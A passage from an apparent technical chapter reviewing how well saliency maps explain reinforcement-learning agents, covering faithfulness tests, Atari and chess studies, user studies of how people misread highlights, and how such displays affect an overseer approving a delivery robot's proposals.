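A saliency map, like a generated image, can draw attention to features that had no effect on the agent's choice. Designers can check for this by changing the highlighted features, scrambling the agent's network, comparing several explanation methods, and altering the situation in a simulator. This order makes sense because the early tests take little effort and can rule out a display before anyone builds a simulator.

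### Changing the highest-ranked features

In the robot's usual situation (door open, person in the corridor, battery low), the value score is 4.5 for the battery and 0.5 each for the door and the person. If we fill the battery and run the robot again, it still proposes left with probability 0.665, so the battery, the top-ranked feature, fails the test. SARFA, the method by Puri and colleagues, ranks the door first, and closing the door makes the robot go right.

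Testing the top feature alone is not enough. The drop in Q(left) also ranks the door first, but it gives the person a score of zero, even though emptying the corridor would send the robot right too. A fuller test covers both the highlighted features and the ones left out. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two common measures that DeYoung and colleagues developed for text. If s is the probability of the proposed action and R is the set of highlighted features, then:

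comprehensiveness = s(all features) − s(all features except R)

sufficiency = s(all features) − s(only R)

A good set of features has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the set makes the action much less likely, and a low sufficiency score, because the set supports the action almost by itself.

The two measures can give different results. For example, in the version of the robot with two door sensors, either sensor is enough for the robot to treat the door as open. We remove a reading by switching it to its other value. One display highlights only sensor A, and another highlights only the person.

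| Highlighted feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| sensor A | 0 | 0.406 |
| person | 0.406 | 0.575 |

The person does better on comprehensiveness, and sensor A does better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict how much the output changes. They argue that designers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

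Comprehensiveness shows the overseer which readings would change the proposal if they were wrong. A fault in sensor A alone would not change it. Sufficiency shows which readings the overseer needs to confirm. If one door sensor and the person reading are correct, the robot would go left whatever the other readings were.

With images, the result also depends on the size of the patches the tester removes, what replaces them and which output the tester measures, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans. The paper also describes a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues removed the high-scoring features, retrained the model and found that several scoring methods did little better than random rankings. Retraining lets the model get used to the altered images, but it produces a new agent, so the result may not apply to the one whose proposal the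 overseer is judging.

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) tested neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. Changing the highest-scoring location switched the network's choice in about 47–52% of steps, and changing the top five switched it in at most 56%. The highlighted locations may still have mattered in the other steps, since changing them can lower the chosen stop's probability without another stop overtaking it.

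Afifi repeated the test on copies of the networks with random weights, and the choice switched in 12–27% of steps. This shows the effect depends partly on what the networks learned. Changing randomly chosen locations in the trained networks would be a better test of the scores, because some decisions were so close that almost any change might have switched them.

### Randomising the network's weights

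Suppose the robot's display always highlighted the nearest door, without using the robot's network. It would often pass the first test, because the door often matters. The designers could detect this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the highlights change, as they should if they reflect what the robot learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer after another, starting from the output. Saliency maps based on plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without any trained network. With some other methods, a bird was still recognisable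 in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so a person could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, applies this test to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Using black patches instead of blur made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, rather than adding up the changes across all actions, largely solved the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the blur score is not specific to the action it is supposed to explain.

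Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues point out that a map of pure noise passes easily, because two noise maps hardly resemble each other. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on randomisation tests, but much better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

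Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. If only the upper layers are randomized, features that the lower layers filter out still can't affect the output, so Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should keep some of its shape. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed on specially designed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. It seems reasonable to reject a map that stays the same when every weight is randomized, but not to use the test to rank the methods that pass.

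### Comparing several methods

Huber, Limmer and André also compared the methods with an insertion test. It works as follows:

1. Replace the whole game image with a filler, either black or random pixels.
2. Restore 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest.
3. Run the agent after each step and record its output for the action it originally chose.
4. Plot these outputs and measure the area under the curve. A large area means that the output rose quickly, so the map ranked influential pixels highly.

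They chose insertion because they thought deletion was too similar to how these methods draw their maps. They measured two outputs: the Q-value, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's estimate of the state's value. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man, leaving out LIME, which they tested in three versions:

| Output and filler | Black patches | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
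|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

With a black filler, SARFA scores best on the advantage and black patches score best on the Q-value. This fits the two methods' purposes, because SARFA is designed to explain the choice between actions. But with a random-pixel filler, SARFA has the lowest advantage score in the table. Across the four games, no method did well on every measure. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on the advantage with random-pixel filler, though the margins were tiny compared with the variation between states.

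Much of this depends on how well the method matches the test. When the researchers drew SARFA's maps for Ms. Pac-Man with blur, its score for the advantage rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in the test with random pixels, but its results with the black filler fell to about the level of random maps. They conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to a particular kind of change. This is a serious limitation for an overseer, since neither black patches nor random pixels resemble anything likely to happen in a real corridor.

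SARFA's results also warrant caution. The benchmark's appendix defines SARFA's relevance term K as the divergence D itself, whereas Puri and colleagues use 1/(1 + D), so in the appendix K rises with D instead of falling. For the robot, closing the door leaves the balance between going right and waiting unchanged, so D is 0 and the appendix's formula would give the door a score of 0 instead of 0.73. If the researchers' code used the same formula, they tested a different method from the one Puri and colleagues proposed.

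Methods can also pass equally well while highlighting different features. Afifi compared three gradient-based methods and found that their average rates of switching the route planner's choice differed by at most 0.02. For one type of network, however, plain gradients gave about 60% of the total score to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline, gave the largest share to delivery time windows. A dispatcher could get a different explanation depending on which method the software used.

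Afifi also trained each network several times from different random starting points. Two versions of the same network had the same highest-scoring location only about half the time. The versions may have learned to rely on different locations, so this mismatch doesn't show that the maps were wrong. But it is a reason not to reuse one network's explanation for another, even if both have the same design and perform equally well.

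### Agreement with chess experts

Another option is to compare the map with what experts consider important. Puri and colleagues did this with 100 chess puzzles, in which three players rated above 2200 marked the important pieces.

The experts' answers describe why the correct move works, not what Stockfish computed. A fourth expert who marked the same puzzles without running Stockfish would probably agree closely with the majority, but those answers would contain no information about the program. If an agent found the right move only because it had memorised the position of an unrelated pawn, a faithful map would highlight that pawn and score lower for doing so.

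Huber, Limmer and André make the same objection, that the puzzles measure whether maps match human reasoning. The dataset is still useful for designing readable displays, and a map that disagrees with the experts may help a researcher find a flaw in the agent. But the dataset measures plausibility, so a high score cannot replace the other tests.

### Changing the situation in a simulator

The tests so far mostly alter the agent's input or its network, but people usually draw broader conclusions from a map, such as "the agent has learned to aim at gaps in the wall." To test such a claim, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the agent responds as the claim predicts.

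Atrey, Clary and Jensen found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers rarely tested whether the highlighted features drove the agent's action. In all 46 claims they surveyed, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support. Some were also hard to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it isn't clear what experiment could show a misunderstanding.

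They propose a template for testable claims: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the robot, a claim might be that the person is salient, so the robot has learned to recognise people, which results in it keeping out of occupied corridors. The earlier counterfactual with the left door closed disproves this claim, because the robot then goes right even though the person is still there.

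They also distinguish three kinds of intervention, which the table illustrates with a robot that has a camera:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | only the pixels | blur part of the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | the situation, but not the concept under study | move the person a metre along the same corridor |
| Fat-hand | the situation and, unintentionally, the concept under study | move the person so far that the corridor is now empty |

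Atrey and colleagues prefer to test claims about behaviour with semantics-preserving interventions rather than the distortions most saliency methods use. They used Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit, and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps for agents playing two games.

A popular explanation for the highlighted tunnel in Breakout is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted it and the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

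The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was. This is evidence against the agent having a general ability to recognise tunnels, but it may still have learned to aim at the one it usually makes. The experiment measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it does not show how the agent would have played with the tunnel in a new place.

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, changing it to random numbers, fixing it at one value, and counting down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of play.

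All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern as in normal play. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although its table gives very small p-values for three of the four. Changes in reward and saliency were therefore probably related, but only weakly.

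The map correctly highlighted the score, because changing the score disrupted the agent's play. This result is nevertheless often taken as a failure of the map. The map could not show what the agent used the score for. It also could not show whether a particular change would be harmless or fatal, since very similar maps accompanied very different results.

**Enemy distance in Amidar.** Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found little relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency in the object maps. They were testing an impression that enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers then moved enemies closer and further away. The correlations for the five enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none were significant.

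The blur maps better illustrate why the intervention was necessary. During normal play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one showed a significant relationship between salience and distance, and it was weak. Something else that changed during play may have produced the original pattern.

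### What "exploratory, not explanatory" means

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one, because several explanations can fit the same map. In Amidar, a map that highlights the score would fit an agent that linked higher scores with higher rewards, or one that had memorised which move to make at each score. A researcher can use the map to think of both explanations, but needs an experiment to choose between them.

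The reasoning should apply to any agent, but the experiments cover only two deterministic games and agents without memory, all trained with one algorithm, A2C. The researchers also picked the three claims because the behaviour looked interesting, unusual or well known, rather than sampling randomly from the 46 in their survey. The study shows that appealing interpretations can fail, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

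The criticism also applies more strongly to claims about an agent's strategy, such as "the robot avoids people", than to a counterfactual about one state. The software can check the counterfactual directly, so a cautious display would show only that.

More recent work mostly supports this conclusion and makes the maps more systematic. Beylier and colleagues present their saliency totals for each object as a step beyond exploratory use. Averaging makes it harder for a researcher to pick one convincing picture. But the Amidar experiment also averaged saliency over a fixed area and many runs, and the averages did not reveal how the agent would behave. Even with a more systematic measure of saliency, researchers still have to intervene to establish what the agent does with a feature.

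*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) includes interventions in its benchmark. It uses three agents trained in Crafter: one prefers achievements involving diamonds, one prefers a large inventory, and one loses reward for attacking monsters. Its tools include SHAP scores and a state editor, which changes the state and reruns the agent. In the benchmark, the editor's results count as faithful because they come directly from the agent's decisions, while SHAP scores count as useful but possibly noisy evidence. A language model then reads the finished explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a new state. Using agents with different preferences is a sensible precaution, because general knowledge of Crafter would not be enough to tell them apart.

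Researchers can also test explanation methods on a system where they already know the right answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they had planted the relevant feature themselves. The paper offers a simulated Atari console in which researchers can trace how every part affects the screen. It provides a foundation for testing explanation methods but does not yet test any agent's maps. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust, although success would not guarantee that it works on a trained network.

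### What a map can miss even if it passes

A map of the current state leaves out whatever the agent remembers. Suppose the robot passed the right corridor a minute ago, found it blocked by boxes, and stored this in its network's memory. It might now go left even though its current reading shows nobody in the right corridor. Changing the door reading could still flip the action, so the door would pass the first test, but the display would not show the boxes. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with memory, because earlier changes could affect later decisions.

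As in the traffic simulation, the map leaves out the action's expected consequences. Huber, Limmer and André add that rewards arriving much later may influence a decision without being visible in the current state.

Highlighting individual features also doesn't show the relations between them. For example, the robot might hand over a parcel only if the number on the recipient's badge matches the number on the label. Changing either number alone would stop the handover, so both would be highlighted and both would pass the test. The overseer might conclude that the robot was looking for those particular numbers, when it would have accepted any matching pair. To find this out, someone would have to change both numbers to the same new value.

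### Using maps to decide what to test

A saliency map may still be useful even if it only suggests what to test. The survey by Atrey and colleagues includes good examples. Annasamy and Sycara's maps of Ms. Pac-Man suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its usual moves. In Space Invaders, their maps suggested that the agent had a habit of shooting from the far left, which helped to clear a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the formation, the agent repeated this strategy and failed.

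This is a good argument for giving maps to developers, who can spend an afternoon setting up an experiment. In both cases the researchers learned something important about the agents, though the maps alone would not have proved it. But the examples don't show that the maps were necessary, since someone watching the agents play might have thought of the same tests. A map can also direct attention away from a feature that it wrongly leaves out, as the robot's map would if either of the robot's two door sensors could replace the other.

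An overseer with a few seconds to decide has no time to design an experiment, but the software can test each highlighted reading before showing the proposal. The robot's display could then show "changes the action" beside the door and the person, and "does not change the action" beside the battery.

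## How different observers read the same highlighted features

A label such as "changes the action" still leaves the observer to work out why the feature matters to the agent. Two versions of the delivery robot could produce the same map for different reasons. The designers trained the collision robot with a penalty for hitting people. The delay robot has no such penalty, but people slow it down and late deliveries earn it less. Both robots can sense how much of the corridor is clear. With the left door open and the battery low, their Q-values are:

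| Right corridor | Q(left), both robots | Q(right), collision robot | Q(right), delay robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a person blocks it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a standing person leaves half of it clear | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |

When a person blocks the corridor, both robots propose left. Removing the person lowers Q(left) − Q(right) by 2 for either robot, so the person gets the same score and highlight. An observer could easily read that highlight as caution. They would be right about the collision robot but wrong about the delay robot, which drives past anyone who leaves it half the corridor. The attribution is correct for both robots, but the observer has added a motive that the delay robot doesn't have.

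### Guessing the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. They showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions, one at a time, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. In this game, eating an energy pill temporarily turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them.

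| Agent's goal | Reward | Most common answer from saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| eat dots | +1 per dot | eat energy pills and ghosts |
| eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each | survive |
| survive | +0.5 per time step alive | eat energy pills and ghosts |
| lose a life | −0.5 per time step alive | eat dots |

The saliency maps came from SARFA. The other explanations were a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, and a sentence describing its next action. Each participant answered four questions about each kind of explanation and rated their confidence in each answer. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of answers at each confidence level in brackets.

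| Explanation | Overall | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

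People who saw saliency maps felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those answers were correct. Confidence predicted correctness better with the videos, if we exclude the five very unconfident answers. Participants also rated the maps as easier to understand than the reward forecasts (3.23 against 3.01 on a five-point scale), although they identified the goal more often from the forecasts.

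Towers and colleagues suggest that saliency maps work for this task only if the features people consider relevant to a goal match the ones the network uses. If they don't match, people will consistently choose the wrong goal. For example, someone might expect an agent whose goal is to lose a life to attend to the ghosts, and pick another goal if the map highlights dots.

The explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. An accuracy of 22.5% over 400 answers is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show that the maps pushed people towards wrong answers. The pattern in the first table could also be chance. If everyone had guessed, the correct goal would have come top for none of the four agents about a third of the time. The strongest sign of a shared misreading is that 37 of 100 answers about the agent trying to lose a life were "eat dots", while no other goal got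 more than 25.

The task was also poorly suited to saliency maps, because SARFA explains the agent's next action rather than its long-term goal. The plain description of the next action did little better than the maps. The study is therefore good evidence that people shouldn't infer goals from these maps, but it doesn't show that people misunderstand which features affected the action.

Towers and colleagues admit other limits. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, even though a comprehension question came before each kind of explanation. Participants answered only four questions per kind, and there were no attention checks later in the survey. The agents also sometimes played badly, which may have made their goals harder to recognise.

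Participants' backgrounds did little to predict their accuracy. Towers and colleagues found that age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and Ms. Pac-Man together accounted for about 22% of the variation (R² = 0.221). Some of that is probably chance, because a regression on several characteristics will always fit a sample of 100 people to some extent. An employer could not safely choose overseers by asking whether they knew about AI.

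### Comparing the map with one's own reasons

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a more precise account of how people interpret a map. They propose that people start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would. People then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible decision, and favour the decision whose imagined map is the closest match. For an image x, a saliency map e and a possible decision c, the theory is:

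P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

P(c | x) is the person's belief in decision c before seeing the map. The similarity is between the real map and the one they imagine for c, and λ controls how quickly their belief in c drops as the two maps grow more different.

The theory concerns image classifiers, but it also fits the two robots. Suppose an observer at first thinks the two robots are equally likely. They expect the collision robot's map to highlight the person and the delay robot's map to highlight the free floor space. These imagined maps have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the real map, respectively. If λ is 5, the observer's belief that this is the collision robot rises from 50% to 88%. It should stay at 50%, because both robots produce this map.

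To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked people to predict which of two labels a classifier had given each of 89 images. Forty-one people saw only the images, and 46 also saw saliency maps. The imagined maps came from other participants, who outlined the regions they considered important for each label. Without a saliency map, people expected the classifier to choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it had misclassified 59 of the images. The maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, but made them slightly worse when it was right. On 33 of the 89 images, people's predictions were less accurate with a map than without one.

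The theory's predictions closely matched the participants' answers, with a rank correlation of 0.86, partly because the theory used the answers of people without maps as its starting beliefs. But adding the comparison between maps to these beliefs made the predictions significantly more accurate, which supports the main idea.

A highlight can also take attention away from other features. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that this happens when an explanation conflicts with a strong prior belief. The reader concentrates on the surprising feature and gives it too much causal weight. An overseer who assumes that people in corridors always step aside might be surprised to see a person highlighted and forget to check the door.

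In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in new images, and to list features that it responded to or ignored. Saliency maps prompted participants to mention features of the kind that such maps highlight, but raised the share of correct predictions only from 55.1% to 60.7%. Learning which parts of an image a classifier uses seems to be easier than learning to predict its output.

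### How people read highlighted text

Studies like these can't always show whether a mistake comes from the map or its reader. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps from two methods to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. However, whenever one method conveyed the right concept, the other did not, so some of the maps may themselves have been misleading.

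In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people's judgments with the displayed colours rather than with a model. They highlighted each word of a short review in a randomly assigned shade of red. They then picked one word and asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important it had been to the model. Fifty people each rated 150 words. If people read only the colour, a word's length or position should not affect their ratings.

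Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people did mostly read the display as intended. But other things shifted their ratings as well:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they cover a larger coloured area. Beyond that length, the ratings fell again.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Ratings crept upwards as people worked through the 150 sentences.
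- Words with strong positive or negative meanings seemed more important, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered in a review.

The participants' comments help explain some of this. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. But a model can rely on punctuation, and an overseer would need to know if it did. Other participants treated a very pale highlight as no highlight.

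The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. The effects of word length, sentence length and repeated exposure appeared again, though the ratings levelled off about halfway through the session. In a third study, with 60 people and scores from a real attribution method, word length still mattered, but sentence length and exposure had no significant effect.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a highlighted word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a strongly highlighted "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two words as one phrase. A word seemed less important beside an unrelated word that was more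 strongly highlighted. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the one on the left. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related.

These studies all concern text classifiers and people recruited online, and Jacovi and colleagues describe theirs as only a "proof of existence" for such effects. An agent's overseer would read longer passages and have more at stake. The effects could be weaker for someone who reads carefully, or stronger for someone in a hurry. Still, it would be unwise to assume that two words in the same shade will seem equally important.

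### Correcting the colours or replacing them

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues tested two ways of reducing these distortions. One adjusts the colours, using the statistical model from their first study to predict how important each word will seem, given factors such as its shade, its length and the sentence around it. The software darkens words that people are likely to underrate, lightens words they are likely to overrate, and repeats this until the predicted bias is small.

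The other replaces the colours with a bar chart in a separate area. Every word's bar has the same width, so a long word no longer gets more ink than a short one. Fixed marks for 0 and 1 let people judge each bar against the scale rather than against the other words.

The bar chart removed the effect of word length, but the corrected colours produced a different distortion of about the same size. Ratings stayed steady with the corrected colours as people saw more sentences, although ordinary colours hadn't caused significant drift in this third study either, so there was little to correct. Neither display fixed most of the other effects, and people still judged the bars partly by their rank within the sentence.

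Bars look like the better choice for a robot with a few named readings. After correction, a colour's shade no longer matches the feature's score, so an overseer who saw the corrected display could disagree about a feature with an engineer who saw the original scores. The study did not measure this disadvantage. The correction also depends on ratings from one group of readers, and another group may misread the colours differently.

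### Knowledge, skill and role

Few researchers have compared how experts and novices interpret the same saliency map. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Only one examined users' expertise in the subject of the images, and two examined their expertise in AI.

In the study of subject expertise, radiologists looked for fractures. The more expert radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. Those with less expertise did better with an ordinary heat map than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present. This is only one study, but it suggests that one display may not suit every reader.

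AI expertise seems to help with some tasks but not others. According to Müller, AI experts relied on saliency maps more than less experienced people did when looking for faults in a model, but gained no more than laypeople when classifying images. The evidence on classification comes from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), in which five experts used saliency maps and six saw similar images from the training data. The experts who saw similar images did better, as lay users had. Five people are too few to show whether experts read the maps better than laypeople.

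*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference. But its participants looked at artificial images that show what a part of a network responds to, rather than maps of a single decision. None of these comparisons involved an agent choosing actions.

Subject knowledge can change what a highlight means to someone without necessarily making them more accurate. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, an expert looked at a saliency map for a patient with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the face. The map highlighted the eye region, and the expert took it to emphasise the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. A layperson would probably have seen only that the eyes mattered. The expert's reading is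 more useful if the model did use the slant, but if it used something else about the eyes, such as the distance between them, the expert would have credited it with medical reasoning it had not done.

As with the two robots, the reader has to supply what the map leaves out. Müller found that people use maps easily when the answer depends on a single object in one place, and less easily when it depends on relations between objects or on the whole scene.

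Seniority can affect what people want from an explanation. In a survey of 46 radiologists, *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) found that 86% of senior radiologists wanted explanations to use standardised medical terms, but none of the residents did. Most people in both groups wanted heat maps, though people who want them may not find them easy to understand. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heat maps as less understandable than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24), while a box around the relevant area scored 3.67.

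A person's job also affects what they want to learn from the display. When the robot's map highlights a person, the overseer may see a reason to approve the proposal, an engineer may see a sign that the sensor works, and someone standing in the corridor may see an assurance that the robot will keep away from them. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports early signs that people with and without a technical background perceived the same explanations differently. It proposes giving the same explanation to engineers and passengers of self-driving cars, which would be a good way to study how their conclusions differ.

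### Mistaking exploration for aimlessness

Observers can also misread an action that the features do not explain. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed 816 statements by people who had watched a simulated cleaning robot learn. Many observers took exploration to mean that the robot was acting at random, had no goal or was not learning. Others overlooked gradual improvement or thought that an accidental movement had reached the goal.

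The original study of these observers, *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), also found signs of the opposite mistake. People often described learning as though the agent were thinking its choices over. The same observer could see too much purpose in one action and too little in the next. Demographic differences did not explain the observers' interpretations.

The observers saw the robot's behaviour but no saliency maps. Their mistakes still matter for how a display should warn an overseer that an agent is exploring. If the display showed only "random action", an overseer might conclude that the robot was broken. A clearer warning would be "The robot is trying this action to learn from it. Its current reward estimate is higher for going left." The overseer could then refuse an unsafe action without losing confidence in the robot for the wrong reason.

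Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal called Insight, which would tell people when the agent is learning. It averages the size of the agent's recent prediction errors:

Insight = (1/N) Σ |δ|, where δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here δ is the difference between the total reward the agent expected and its revised estimate one step later. In the simulation, the signal, averaged over five steps, was high early in training and faded as the policy settled. It stayed high near vases, which the robot lost reward for breaking, because the robot hit them too rarely for δ to disappear.

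The signal has not yet been tested with people, and the name "insight" could cause a new misunderstanding. If an agent's rewards were partly random, its errors would stay large even after it had learned everything it could, and the display would keep showing "insight".

### Reducing misreadings

The simplest remedy is to add a caption explaining what the highlight does not mean. For both robots, it could read, "The person changed the choice. This does not show that the robot keeps away from people." The caption is accurate, but there is little direct evidence that such warnings work. The people who most need it may be the least likely to read it. *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025) tracked visual attention to charts and found that, in two of three tests, people with weaker chart-reading skills paid less attention to titles, labels and legends than skilled readers did.

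There is better evidence for adding the missing information. Müller describes several studies that combined the usual map with an indication of what the AI had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar images or a score for each concept. In all of them, the combination was more helpful than the usual map alone. The studies used image classifiers, but designers could do something similar for the robots with reward decomposition. Compared with an empty corridor, the person lowers Q(right) by 2 for both robots. The display could attribute this to expected collisions for the collision robot and to lost time for the delay robot.

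A well-chosen counterfactual would make the same point more concretely. For example, "If the person left half the corridor clear, the robot would drive past them" directly corrects the observer's mistake about the delay robot. Such a counterfactual is only useful if the designers have anticipated the mistake, so they should first ask people what they think the map means.

Training might help too, but practice alone probably won't be enough. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, people rated sentences without feedback, and their ratings were still drifting after 150 of them. Training could add feedback by having the trainee look at a map, predict what the robot would do if the person stepped aside, and then watch the simulator run that situation. Müller mentions studies in which saliency maps taught people to classify images, but that isn't the same as learning to read the maps. Whether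 feedback makes people better at reading an agent's maps is still an open question.

Designers should test how people read the display before relying on it. The method used by Towers and colleagues is a good starting point because the researchers know each agent's true goal. But participants had to choose a goal every time and could express doubt only through their confidence rating. A test should also let them answer that they can't tell the agents apart, which is the right answer when both agents produce the same map of highlighted features.

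A test for the robot's overseers could mix questions they can answer from the display, such as whether the robot would still go left if the corridor were empty, with questions they can't, such as whether the robot would drive past someone standing to one side. The choices would be "yes", "no" and "the display does not show this", each correct equally often. Someone who guessed would get 12 or more out of 20 right only about 1% of the time, so a score of 12 would be enough to rule out guessing, but it would be a low standard for people supervising a robot in a busy building. The designers should look especially closely at confident wrong answers, because those are the ones an overseer is likely to act on.

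The people who will do the job should take the test, using the display they will have. Schuff and colleagues likewise recommend testing each audience and task before trusting a saliency display. It would also make sense to repeat some questions at the end of a long shift, since people may read the same colours differently after seeing them a hundred times.

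## Whether the display helps the overseer decide

An overseer can read every highlight correctly and still approve the wrong action, because the display took too long to read or made a bad proposal look well reasoned. Researchers can only find this out by measuring what people do with the display. They have mainly used four measures:

| Measure | What the person does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
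| Prediction | says what the agent will do next | whether the action is any good |
| Fault-finding | picks out a defective agent or names its defect | whether the person would catch one bad action by a mostly sound agent |
| Refusal | refuses bad proposals and accepts good ones | why the person decided as they did |
| Cost | takes time and reports effort | whether the effort paid off |

Refusal is closest to the overseer's job, but it takes at least two numbers to describe, because a single accuracy figure can hide a serious loss.

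### Two more right decisions, four more bad actions

In a hypothetical example, the delivery robot makes 100 proposals, 20 of them bad, and the same overseer judges them with and without a display.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals refused | 12 | 8 |
| Bad proposals approved | 8 | 12 |
| Good proposals approved | 72 | 78 |
| Good proposals refused | 8 | 2 |
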